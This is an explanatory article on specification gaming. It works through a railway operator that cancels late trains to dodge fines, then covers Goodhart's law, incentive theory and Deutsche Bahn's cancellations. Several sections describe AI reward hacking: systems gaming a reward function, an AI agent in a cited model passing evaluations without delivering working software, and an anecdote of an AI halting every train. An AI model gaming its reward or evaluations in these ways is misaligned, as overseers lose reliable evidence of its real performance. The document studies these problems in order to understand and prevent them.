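# Specification gaming and perverse incentives: the fine for late trains and other cases of gamed measures

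## A fine for late trains and the operator who cancels them

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a rule as written but fails to achieve what its author wanted. People and organisations do it under targets, fines or bonuses, and AI systems do it when researchers train or test them on a score. In a stock example, a government fines a train operator for every late train, and the operator starts cancelling trains that are running late. The operator pays no fines and its punctuality figures rise, but passengers get home later than they would have on the late trains.

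Boston's transit authority fines Keolis, the company that runs its commuter trains, when trains are late, as the Pioneer Institute's *How is Keolis Fined for Late Commuter Rail Trains?* describes. The example below uses an imaginary rail line and round numbers.

### The operator's sum

An hourly line runs 10 trains a day with 300 passengers on each. Every passenger pays £3, so a train brings in £900. Running it costs £500, which the operator saves by cancelling it. On a given day, two trains at different times are each 20 minutes late. The government fines the operator £1,000 for any train that arrives 5 or more minutes late and nothing for a train that does not run.

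If the operator runs one of these trains, it collects £900 in fares, spends £500 and pays the £1,000 fine, so it loses £600. If it cancels the train, it refunds the £900, doesn't spend the £500, and breaks even. The operator is therefore £600 better off for each late train it cancels. This assumes that the passengers board the next train without paying again. If they had to buy new tickets, the operator would gain even more by cancelling.

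Cancelling the two late trains also improves the official punctuality figure, from eight of ten trains on time to eight of eight. This arithmetic is realistic because Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), counts cancellations separately from punctuality, according to its *Ride time*. The 300 people on each late train, who would have lost 20 minutes, wait an hour for the next one.

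| | Run both late trains | Cancel both |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's balance on each of the two trains | −£600 | £0 |
| Operator's balance for the day | £2,000 | £3,200 |
| Reported punctuality | 8 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| Delay per affected train, in passenger-minutes | 6,000 | 18,000 |

The £3 refund does not make up for the wait. A £1,000 fine for 6,000 passenger-minutes works out at about 17p per passenger-minute, and at that rate the 40 extra minutes are worth £6.67 to each passenger.

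The same sum works for any train. Let R be the fares, C the running cost that cancelling saves, F the fine for lateness and K a charge for cancelling, if there is one. Running late leaves the operator with R − C − F, and cancelling leaves it with −K. Cancelling therefore pays whenever

F > R − C + K

that is, whenever the fine exceeds the train's ordinary profit plus the cancellation charge. Here the profit is £400, the fine is £1,000 and K is zero, so the operator cancels. Solving for K gives the charge at which cancelling stops paying: 1,000 − 400 = £600. At exactly £600 the operator has no preference, and at anything more it runs the train.

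That figure works for this train but not for all trains. A late evening train with 50 passengers earns £150 in fares, so running it late would lose £1,350, and an operator charged £600 for cancelling would still cancel it. The government could instead cut the fine to £300. The operator would then run the full train late and make £100, but it would also have less reason to be punctual.

The fine is also the same however long the delay, which would do harm even if operators never cancelled a train. Once a train is 5 minutes late, the operator has lost the £1,000 and has no reason to stop the delay growing to 50 minutes. Suppose a train already 20 minutes late meets a punctual train at a junction and one of them has to wait. Sending the late train first would make the other 6 minutes late and cost the operator a second £1,000. Holding the late train for another 30 minutes costs the operator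 nothing, so it holds the late train. If each train carries 300 people, this adds 9,000 passenger-minutes of delay to avoid 1,800.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, calls these distortions threshold effects. A target puts pressure on those who fall short of it, but it also gives those who beat it a reason to slip back towards it. On this line, the fine gives the operator no reason to run a train on time rather than 4 minutes late. The American government likewise ranks airlines only by the share of their flights that arrive 15 or more minutes late, although it records every flight's delay in minutes. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011) point out that this gives airlines a reason to focus on the flights they expect to arrive about 15 minutes late.

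Charging by the minute would remove the threshold, but an operator could still avoid the fine by cancelling a late train. At £50 a minute, the operator would pay £2,500 for running a train 50 minutes late and nothing for cancelling it.

### Where the fault lies

The specification is the written rule, contract or reward function that determines what earns a reward or a penalty. Here it is the one sentence that sets the fine. The measure is the quantity that the reward or penalty depends on, in this case punctuality. The intended outcome is what whoever wrote the specification wanted, which was for passengers to reach their destinations promptly. Punctuality is a proxy for that outcome, meaning a measure that stands in for one that is hard to count directly. A government can count late trains with a clock, but to count passengers' delay it would have to know who meant to travel, on which train,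 and when they finally arrived.

The proxy is reasonable as long as the operator runs every train, because fewer late trains then generally mean less waiting. It fails once the operator finds a way to change the count without getting anyone home sooner. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

Clearer wording would not have helped, because nobody disputes what it means to arrive 5 or more minutes late. A cancelled train never arrives late, so even the government's own lawyers would have to agree that the operator owes nothing. If the rule instead required trains to run "reasonably punctually", the government and the operator could read it differently in good faith, and a judge or a sharper definition could settle the matter.

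The government could have written a better rule by fining trains that are "late or cancelled", but that would change what the rule counts, not just its wording. The new measure would also have gaps, since the operator could make up time by skipping the last few stations. ORR has closed that gap in its statistics by counting a train that misses a planned stop as a cancellation.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, describe a task at three levels. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy the designer writes down, and the revealed specification is what then happens. On the railway these are prompt journeys, a fine for late arrivals, and cancelled trains. Their own example is compulsory training. Managers want staff to understand a subject, so they require everyone to attend a session once a year,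 and the staff sit through it without listening. In both cases people do exactly what the rule requires, but the design specification fails to capture the ideal one.

### Gaming, rule-breaking and false records

A perverse incentive is a reward or penalty that makes it advantageous to act against its author's purpose. Specification gaming is acting on that incentive. If a dutiful operator ran both late trains and accepted the loss, the fine would still be a perverse incentive, but there would be no gaming.

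How many operators are dutiful depends on their motives, and Bevan and Hood sort public managers into four types. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" do not volunteer their failures but do not manipulate the figures either. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but game its targets when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. The operator in the example need be no worse than a reactive gamer. Bevan and Hood also warn that the mix can shift as people who do not game a target learn what their restraint costs them, which on this line is £1,200 out of a possible £3,200 a day.

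An operator that ran its trains late and refused to pay the fine, or that cancelled trains its contract required it to run, would be breaking the rules rather than gaming them, and the government could enforce the rules it already had.

Operators can also falsify the record, for example by running a train 20 minutes late and logging it as punctual. Zee Business' *Piyush Goyal cracks whip against Indian Railways officials, says stop fudging data* reports that Goyal, India's railway minister, told the zones of Indian Railways to stop manipulating data to make their punctuality look better, after their figures failed to match passengers' reports. In September 2018 Business Standard carried Goyal's statement that recorded punctuality had dipped once automatic loggers began collecting the times. Heavy track works were slowing trains in the same period, so the dip is not a clean measure of how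 much the zones had been inventing. Automatic loggers are the right remedy for false records, but their data would show nothing wrong on the imaginary line, where all eight trains that ran were on time.

Tax law makes similar distinctions. The British tax authority, HMRC, uses "tax planning" for claiming a relief for the purpose Parliament intended, and "avoidance" for "operating within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law" (*No Safe Havens 2019 Annex A Glossary*, 2019). Using an avoidance scheme is not in itself a crime, but using one that relies on false documents may be fraud, as HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2018 to 2019)* explains. By analogy, an operator that escapes the fine by maintaining its engines better is planning, one that cancels trains is avoiding, and one that falsifies the log is committing fraud. The analogy does not extend to the consequences.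 HMRC warns that most avoidance schemes do not work and that their users may have to pay far more than the tax they tried to escape, whereas the operator that cancels its trains owes nothing.

Writers on public services do not all define "gaming" the same way. In *The NHS Performance Framework*, Goddard, Mannion and Smith (1998) use "measure fixation" for managers chasing the reported number instead of the objective behind it, and "misrepresentation" for staff reporting false data. They use "gaming" more narrowly, as in the case of the Soviet manager who held back this year to keep next year's target easy. By their definitions, the railway operator is a case of measure fixation. Bevan and Hood would call it gaming, which they define as reactive subversion such as "hitting the target and missing the point".

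A ministry that sees only the punctuality figure cannot easily tell these situations apart. Bevan and Hood make this point about any target that managers report as met. All may be well, or the managers may have neglected work that nobody measures, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or manipulated the data. All four are possible when an operator reports 100% punctuality.

### The name and the story

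The term "specification gaming" comes from research on AI safety. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small test environments in which a program learns by collecting reward. Each environment also had a second score, hidden from the program, that tracked whether it was behaving as intended. This let them separate problems of specification, one of which they named "reward gaming", from problems of robustness. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, one of the team, compiled a list of such cases titled "Specification gaming examples in AI". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave the term its usual definition, a behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

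In AI, the specification is usually a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training, and gaming it is more often called reward hacking. Jones (2024), in *What is AI alignment?*, lists reward hacking, specification gaming and "Goodharting" as names for one problem, and cautions that people in the field use terms differently.

In the railway example the fault lies in the fine, and Krakovna and colleagues likewise argue that gaming results from a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. A poorer algorithm might miss the loophole and so end up closer to what its designer wanted, just as the operator would have run the late trains if it hadn't noticed that cancelling them avoided the fine.

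One of their everyday examples fits less well. They say that a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers is exploiting a loophole. Most schools forbid copying, so the student is breaking a rule, and the case counts as gaming only if the specification is the marking scheme alone. Whether an act is gaming or rule-breaking depends on which rules one includes. This is less of a problem for an AI system in training, because the reward function is often the only rule.

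They also concede that nobody has an objective way to separate gaming from a welcome surprise. Cancelling a train can be either. If a train on the hourly line is running 70 minutes late, the next one will reach its passengers first, and cancelling the late one does them no harm. Whether the operator has gamed the fine depends on what the passengers lose, which the fine does not measure.

The story of the railway fine circulates in several trades without a named author. Econlife, a blog for economics teachers, tells it about Germany's Deutsche Bahn, which leaves cancelled trains out of its lateness figures. A columnist for the marketing publisher WARC, stranded at Brussels Midi station, guessed that Eurostar had cancelled a train because running it three hours late would have hurt its targets and penalties more, and went on to explain Goodhart's law. In a version where an AI system replaces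 the operator, researchers ask it to design a railway network with the lowest possible risk of collisions, and it halts every train. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* (2025) offers this only as an anecdote.

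## What theory predicts when reward is tied to an imperfect measure

The story of the railway fine is anonymous, but an economist, a psychologist and a management scholar each stated a version of the general claim behind it in the mid-1970s. Economists later turned the claim into a model for calculating the best size of a reward, and AI researchers have since tried to prove when pursuing an imperfect measure does harm.

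### The first statements

In the early 1970s, central banks began to steer the quantity of money to control inflation, and each tended to target whichever definition of money had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the definitions that banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when an authority uses it to control something. In his own later account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists two papers by him in the volumes it published in 1976.

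Most people now know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart credits that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 paper *'Improving ratings'* dealt with the auditing of British universities. Her version covers any measure and allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart claimed only that a relationship between two quantities, such as money and inflation, tends to collapse.

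Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularities Goodhart had in mind are genuine but depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. A new fine changes those institutions. Goodhart's law is therefore close to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's point that people change their behavior when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy stop holding. Goodhart thinks his law is slightly more general because the authority that sets a target also has a motive to show that it met the target. It may change its own conduct, or overlook manipulation by the people it regulates, to claim success.

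Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, wrote that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. His examples included police forces under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Some forces corrupted the number by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Prosecutors also gave burglars lighter sentences for admitting to more unsolved burglaries, and a researcher who had observed this believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed.

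Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal. His most telling example comes from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote counts, even though vote counting had elaborate precautions and the census had few. He explained that votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had not been used that way until recently. This is one city and an after-the-fact explanation, but it suggests that the stakes attached to a number matter more than the safeguards around it.

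*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updates a 1975 article that collected examples of managers rewarding behaviour they were trying to discourage and failing to reward the behaviour they hoped to see. One American insurer judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but seldom when they were overpaid, and new recruits soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

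Another of Kerr's cases is weaker. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of 598 proceedings completed there in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr implies that the two facts are connected. But families may start these proceedings mostly when the incapacity is plain, and nobody can tell how much the fee contributed without figures from a county that pays a flat fee.

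Kerr attributed some bad reward systems to managers' fondness for simple numbers and to some parts of a job being easier to see than others. He also suspected hypocrisy, since rewarders may be getting what they want while claiming to want something else. For example, a government that mainly wants good headlines about punctuality would not object to an operator cancelling late trains. He added that concern for fairness sometimes outweighs efficiency. Boettger and Greer's *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) defended many of the arrangements Kerr had ridiculed. It argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. On that view, we can't judge an inconsistent reward to be a mistake without knowing the organisation's other goals.

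### Baker's model of a distorted measure

None of these writers could calculate how strong a reward should be, and the economic theory of the time could not help them, as Gibbons (2001) admits in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a review of the field. In the classic model, an employer pays a worker a salary plus a share of output. A larger share motivates the worker more, but because output depends partly on luck, it also exposes a cautious worker to more risk. Gibbons writes that the model "cannot even express Kerr's title", because it assumes the employer can measure everything it cares about.

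It could explain gaming that arises from the shape of a reward, such as reduced effort once a target is met. Explaining gaming of the measure itself required a different model, which the economist George Baker supplied in 1992. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) later described performance measures by how much they distort behaviour and how much risk they carry. The version below follows Gibbons and leaves out risk by assuming an operator that cares only about its average income.

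Suppose the operator chooses amounts a₁ and a₂ of two actions, written together as a. Their value to the government is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f₁ and f₂ are what a unit of each action is worth. The measure equals g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The government pays a fixed sum s plus b for every point on the measure, so b is the incentive strength. The actions cost the operator ½a·a = ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each additional unit of an action costs more than the one before.

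An additional unit of action 1 brings the operator bg₁ and costs it a₁, so the operator increases action 1 until a₁ = bg₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = bg₂, so a = bg. The operator's behaviour therefore depends only on what the measure records, g, and how much the government pays for it, b, and not on the government's values, f.

The surplus is the value of the actions minus their cost. Payments only move money between the two parties, so they drop out, and substituting a = bg leaves

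surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g)

This rises with b at first and then falls. It peaks where f·g − b(g·g) = 0, which gives the best incentive strength:

b = f·g / g·g

Putting that value back in gives a surplus of (f·g)² / (2 g·g). For comparison, a government that could simply choose the actions itself would set a = f and get ½(f·f). Since f·g equals the lengths of f and g multiplied by the cosine of the angle θ between them, the best surplus under the measure is

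½(f·f) × cos²θ

that is, the ideal surplus times the squared cosine of the angle. If f and g point the same way, the government loses nothing by paying for the measure. If they are at right angles, no payment achieves anything.

For the trains, let action 1 be effort to run on time and action 2 be cancelling late trains. Each unit of effort is worth 3 to passengers and each unit of cancelling is worth −2, so f = (3, −2). Both actions improve the punctuality figure equally, so g = (1, 1). Since f·g is 1 and g·g is 2, the best b is 0.5. The surplus is 0.25, compared with an ideal of ½(9 + 4) = 6.5.

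| Incentive strength | Effort to run on time | Cancelling | Score on the measure | Value of the actions | Cost to the operator | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | −6 |

If a government that valued punctual running at 3 also paid 3 for it, the measure would rise to six times its level at an incentive strength of 0.5, but the surplus would fall to −6. Any incentive strength above 1 is worse than no incentive.

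Suppose cancellations count against the operator, so g = (1, −1). Then f·g is 5, the best b rises to 2.5 and the surplus rises to 6.25, or 96% of the ideal. The rest is lost because the new measure weighs punctuality and cancellations equally, while passengers weigh them three to two. Here a₂ is −2.5, which makes sense only if zero stands for the ordinary level of cancellations and the operator can go below it, for instance by keeping spare drivers. If zero instead means no cancellations at all, a₂ cannot be negative, the ideal surplus is 4.5, and the corrected measure attains all of it with b = 3.

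Here, changing the measure helps more than adjusting the payment. With g = (1, 1), no payment yields a surplus above 0.25. Changing what the measure counts multiplies the surplus by 25 and makes a payment five times as strong worthwhile.

Baker's model also explains why a measure can be highly correlated with what the government wants and still be a bad target. Gibbons, drawing on Baker, points out that two figures can rise and fall together because the same outside events affect both. Snow makes trains late and gets passengers home late, so over a winter the punctuality figure may track passengers' delays almost perfectly. But the fine affects the operator's choices, not the weather, so the measure is a good target only if the actions that raise it also bring about the intended outcome. Data from before the fine cannot show whether they do, because nobody then had a reason to raise the measure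 for its own sake. Goodhart's central bankers were relying on data of that kind.

### When part of the job is hard to measure

Baker's cost formula assumes that doing more of one action does not make the other harder. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied tasks that compete for the same person's time and attention, and concluded that weak incentives, or none, can then be the best choice.

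Suppose a train guard divides an eight-hour shift between getting trains away on time and helping passengers, and has no preference between the two. The railway can measure prompt departures but has no good measure of help. It needs both, so suppose the value of the shift is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On fixed pay, the guard has no reason to refuse an even split, which is worth 4 × 4 = 16. With any bonus for prompt departures, the guard earns most by spending all eight hours on them, and the value falls to 8 × 0 = 0. Fixed pay is therefore better than any such bonus, even though the railway can measure one of the two tasks perfectly.

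Help collapses completely only because this guard is indifferent between the tasks. A guard who enjoyed helping passengers would give it up only for a larger bonus. In both cases, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentive should be on any other task that competes with it. An employer who wants a strong incentive for prompt departures therefore has to find a way to measure help as well, or give the two tasks to different people and tie pay to results only for the dispatcher.

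Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusion relies largely on the assumptions that the tasks compete and that the worker dislikes risk. Baker strengthened the case for weak incentives by reaching a similar recommendation for workers who do not mind risk, provided the measure diverges from the employer's real aim.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies both models to AI systems trained on a score, and derives an index to predict which qualities of a system's output the training will distort. It argues that the models transfer to AI because developers can inspect the reward function, which makes the structure of the measure unusually transparent. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) changes the agent. Baker's operator cares about the measure only because it brings in money, whereas the AI agent in this model values the score itself as well as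 the firm's profit, so it may spend computing capacity on passing performance evaluations without delivering the software the firm wanted. In the basic version of the model, the owner cannot remove this behaviour by contract, but in an extension the owner can reduce it by paying for verification.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Developers train an AI system by searching through a very large number of possible behaviours for one that scores well. How hard they search, which researchers call optimisation pressure, corresponds to the strength of an incentive offered to a person. A proxy can fail under this pressure even if nobody is trying to cheat. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants.

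The regressional variant comes from selection. A ministry that gives a contract to last year's most punctual operator is choosing partly for good management and partly for mild weather, and the weather will not carry over to next year. The winner will probably be less punctual than its record suggests, even though everyone behaved honestly and the figures were right.

In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it. As punctuality rises from 85% to 92%, journeys may well get shorter. But to reach 99.9%, a line might have to run so few trains that none could delay another, and passengers would wait hours for each.

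The causal variant arises when the measure and the goal share a cause but the measure does not itself produce the goal. Good track, for example, makes trains punctual and journeys short. If the ministry sees that punctual lines have short journeys and adds ten minutes to every timetable, punctuality rises but journeys get no shorter, because the track is unchanged.

In the adversarial variant, someone with their own aims learns what the measure rewards, as with the operator that cancels late trains to save money. Of the four variants, only this one has to involve specification gaming. So a ministry cannot conclude that an operator gamed its punctuality figure just because the figure is misleading.

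### Pursuing a proxy without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out what happens when a reward function leaves out something that people care about. In their model, a person cares about all of the world's attributes, which draw on limited resources, but the AI system's reward function covers only some of them. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places this work in the same tradition as economists' models of employers and workers.

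In a simple example, a train operator can divide a budget of 10 between punctuality and cleanliness. Passengers' welfare is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two amounts, so the first pounds spent on either matter most. The operator initially spends 2 on punctuality and 5 on cleaning, leaving 3 idle, and welfare is 2.3. If the government rewards only punctuality, the operator first spends the idle money on it, raising welfare to 3.2. Any further spending on punctuality must then come out of the cleaning budget. With 9 spent on punctuality and 1 on cleaning, welfare is back down to 2.2. At 9.9 and 0.1 it is just below zero, and it falls without limit as spending on cleaning approaches zero.

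Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell established the conditions under which pursuing any incomplete proxy indefinitely drives overall welfare arbitrarily low. They also found that a person who can revise the proxy can do better. In the example, a government that inspected the trains once the idle money had run out, and then added cleanliness to the contract, would keep the gain and avoid the loss. The early improvement is a problem for such a government, because a bad measure can look successful at first.

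Skalse and colleagues (2022) asked whether a proxy could be safe to pursue no matter how strongly it is optimized. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of behaviours in opposite orders, so that a system could raise its score by switching to a worse behaviour. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two of their theorems, the second in corrected form. If the available behaviours include an open set, meaning some behaviour together with every slight variation on it, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score, which makes it useless. If the number of behaviours is finite, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that does not match the true ranking, under a mild condition on how the behaviours differ.

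A proxy that cannot be gamed when an operator must choose a single timetable can become gameable when the operator may mix timetables. Suppose timetables A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 to passengers, and the proxy scores A and B at 1 and C at 0. The proxy does not separate A from B, but it never scores a worse timetable above a better one. If the operator can vary the timetable from day to day, running A on half the days and C on the rest is worth 2 on average and scores 0.5. Running B on 60% of days and C on the rest is worth only 1.6 but scores 0.6.

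This theorem is about what is possible, and it is easy to overstate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, summarises Skalse and colleagues as defining reward hacking by its result, a proxy whose pursuit lowers true performance. Their actual definition is weaker, because a hackable pair needs only one reversal, and a system trained on the proxy may never come near it. In the timetable example, A and B score highest on the proxy, so an operator that maximised the score would end up with one of the two best timetables.

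An unhackable proxy can still be a poor one to train on. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient, a training method that shifts a system step by step towards behaviour that scores higher. Errors in the reward can slow training even when they leave the ranking of behaviours intact, and the system can keep producing mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. Other errors speed training up. Skalse and colleagues' theorems concern only how a proxy ranks behaviours, which is only part of what makes it a good one.

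A proxy can also fail badly when it rewards something useful. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), lecture notes from a Stanford course, discusses the mistake of rewarding a means as though it were an end. Its example has three states, retold here with a train. In the first, the operator waits for a crew and a clear line, and the reward is 0. In the second, the train stands at the platform, staffed and ready, and the reward is −1 a minute. In the third, the train arrives, the reward is 100, and the operator goes back to waiting. The wait lasts 100 minutes on average, and the other two states last a minute each unless the operator chooses to keep the train at the platform.

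An operator that sends the train out each time earns 99 over a cycle of 102 minutes, or about 0.97 a minute. Suppose the government pays 5 for every minute that a train stands ready, because a train must be ready before it can arrive. Sending trains out then brings in about 1.03 a minute, while leaving one at the platform forever brings in 5 a minute. The operator therefore leaves it there, and the true result is −1 a minute, the worst possible in this example.

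Nobody in this story rewarded anything undesirable. The reward for readiness was a twentieth of the reward for arriving, and Van Roy's theorem is that even a small reward of this kind leads to the worst outcome if the final goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves a companion result for rewards that a system learns from people's choices. People often prefer a situation because of where it is likely to lead, and the standard learning method can mistake this for a preference for the situation itself. The proofs concern one deliberately simple example. They show that a small error in the reward can cause a large error in the result, but not how many real tasks work this way.

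### When the harm is mild and when it is severe

If pushing a proxy helps at first and hurts later, one remedy is to stop in time. Karwowski and colleagues (2023) found a geometric reason for the turning point. They represent every behaviour available to a system as a point inside a solid with flat faces. Training on the proxy moves the system in the direction that the proxy rewards, and each step also makes some progress towards the true goal as long as that direction is less than 90 degrees from the goal's. When the system reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along it. Its new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the goal's, and then raising the score further moves the system away from what people wanted.

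Their stopping rule requires the developer to know an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the goal. Training halts as soon as continuing would make the system do worse on any goal within that limit, which guarantees that the system never passes the turning point. Baker's model uses the same kind of angle, which was about 79 degrees for the punctuality fine and 11 degrees once cancellations counted. Because the rule guards against the worst goal within the limit, it will often stop a system that could safely have continued.

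*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a related argument. If the proxy's error stays within some limit for behaviours within a given distance of a familiar starting point, then a system that cannot go beyond that distance cannot overstate its performance by more than that limit. For example, an operator allowed to alter only two trains a day could not distort the punctuality figure by more than two trains' worth. The proof is two lines long, but its premise is hard to establish, because someone has to find out how the error grows with distance for the measure in question.

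*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the same approach and reaches a more alarming conclusion. It measures how much information a proxy contains about the true reward and proves that, unless this amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable system pursuing the proxy will cause a catastrophe and would have done better to ignore the proxy. But a system whose capabilities are sufficiently limited can use even a modest amount of information to improve on present performance. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". Both results depend heavily on the word "sufficiently", and they give no way to tell which one applies to an actual system.

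Other researchers have asked which kinds of measurement error make strong selection dangerous. A measure can be written as the goal plus an error. Either part can be light-tailed, like people's heights, which almost never stray far from the average, or heavy-tailed, like incomes, which are occasionally enormous. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three regimes that depend on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. If the goal does, selecting for higher scores continues to find better performers, and Goodhart's law is benign. As the error's tail grows heavier, the law becomes weak, meaning that further selection achieves nothing, and then strong, meaning that further selection makes things worse.

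Suppose a ministry ranks 1,000 stations by punctuality. If each station's clock is wrong by a few seconds in either direction, the top ten will be well-run stations. If a handful of clocks have stopped and record every train as punctual, the top ten will be stations with broken clocks. If the clocks break mostly at neglected stations, the top ten will be worse run than average. Small clock errors therefore do little harm however few stations the ministry selects, but stopped clocks do more harm the fewer it selects.

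Earlier proofs of this sort usually assumed that the error was independent of the goal, which fails when neglected stations have broken clocks. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption. They found that dependence between goal and error does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. They also constructed an example with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error in which selecting too hard does harm, at a rate that depends on how heavy the error's tail is.

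Training on an imperfect proxy can even improve a system more than training on the true criterion. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies systems trained by imitating successful attempts, and gives an exact formula for the improvement when a proxy decides which attempts count as successes. The improvement under the proxy, divided by the improvement under the true criterion, equals the correlation between the two across the available actions, multiplied by a factor comparing how sharply each separates good actions from bad. If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy separates actions twice as sharply, the system improves 1.6 times as much as it would with the true criterion. If the correlation is negative, the system gets worse. As in Baker's model, the proxy has to agree with the goal over the available choices. The formula covers a single round of imitation, and the correlation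 can change as later rounds lead the system into different situations.

### What the proofs take for granted

All of these models assume an agent that finds the most rewarding action and takes it. Baker's operator calculates the best response to every payment, and the AI results mostly concern a system that has fully optimised its score or could do so. Actual operators overlook loopholes, and some decline to use the ones they notice. Kerr acknowledged that some soldiers will be patriotic and some ball players will play for the team whatever the rewards are.

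The models also assume that someone has already written down the goal. Baker's formula needs f, the true worth of each action, but the government fined late trains because it could not measure that directly. Small errors in f change the recommended incentive a great deal. The example put the cost of a unit of cancelling at 2, which made the best incentive strength 0.5. At a cost of 1, the best incentive strength doubles to 1 and the surplus quadruples. At a cost of 3, it is best to have no fine. Theory alone cannot establish which cost is right, what share of operators would cancel a train, or what their passengers would lose.

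## What railways have done under punctuality measures

Railway records give only patchy evidence of how many operators would cancel a late train and what their passengers would lose. The records come from Germany, Britain, Australia and Japan, and consist of leaked staff messages, counts that ministries and regulators released on request, and one accident inquiry. The loopholes that operators used depended on what each country measured.

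### Deutsche Bahn's empty expresses

Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned German railway, publishes a punctuality rate for its long-distance trains. *Kundenbezogene Pünktlichkeitserfassung bei der Deutschen Bahn AG* (Bundesregierung, 2019), the German government's reply to members of parliament, describes how the company calculates it. The rate is the share of arrivals at all stops in Germany that are no more than 5 minutes 59 seconds late. Cancelled trains are not counted, because a train that never reaches a station has no arrival there.

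The imaginary fine has the same gap, but here the company mainly risks its reputation. Deutsche Bahn's punctuality rate fell from 78.5% in 2017 to 62.5% in 2024, and its chief executive, Richard Lutz, lost his job in August 2025. His successor, Evelyn Palla, promised at least 60% for 2026 and kept the government's target of 70% by the end of 2029, according to Daily Sabah's *German railway punctuality deteriorated further in 2025* (2026).

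In September 2025 the magazine Der Spiegel reported, from internal memoranda and staff group chats, that Deutsche Bahn was cancelling trains that could have run. Logan, in *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats*, summarises its two main examples. On 16 September the company cancelled ICE 616, an express from Munich to Hamburg, citing "short-notice staff shortages". According to the magazine, the chats showed that the real purpose was to improve overall punctuality. On 11 September the company cancelled a delayed express at Cologne, allegedly for the same purpose. Staff told Der Spiegel that both trains went on to their destinations without passengers.

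Deutsche Bahn denied that it generally cancels late but serviceable trains to improve its statistics. It acknowledged that it sometimes ends a service early, and said it has to limit delays to other trains as well as to the late one. It said the step made sense in the two September cases because passengers had other ways to travel. Three months later it told NPR (*Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst*, 2025) that it does not embellish its data, and that Der Spiegel had relied on "chat messages between dispatchers" rather than the data behind the statistics.

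That last reply does not address the allegation, because the dispute is about why dispatchers cancelled certain trains. Der Spiegel did not accuse the company of recording trains that never ran or of logging late trains as punctual. The statistics don't record dispatchers' motives, so chats between dispatchers are a sensible place to look for them.

The company's other defence is stronger, because "improving overall punctuality" is ambiguous. Cancelling a late train's remaining stops may let the trains behind it run on time, which helps their passengers. It also removes those stops from the punctuality rate, which raises the figure without helping passengers. A dispatcher who writes that a cancellation is good for punctuality could mean either effect or both.

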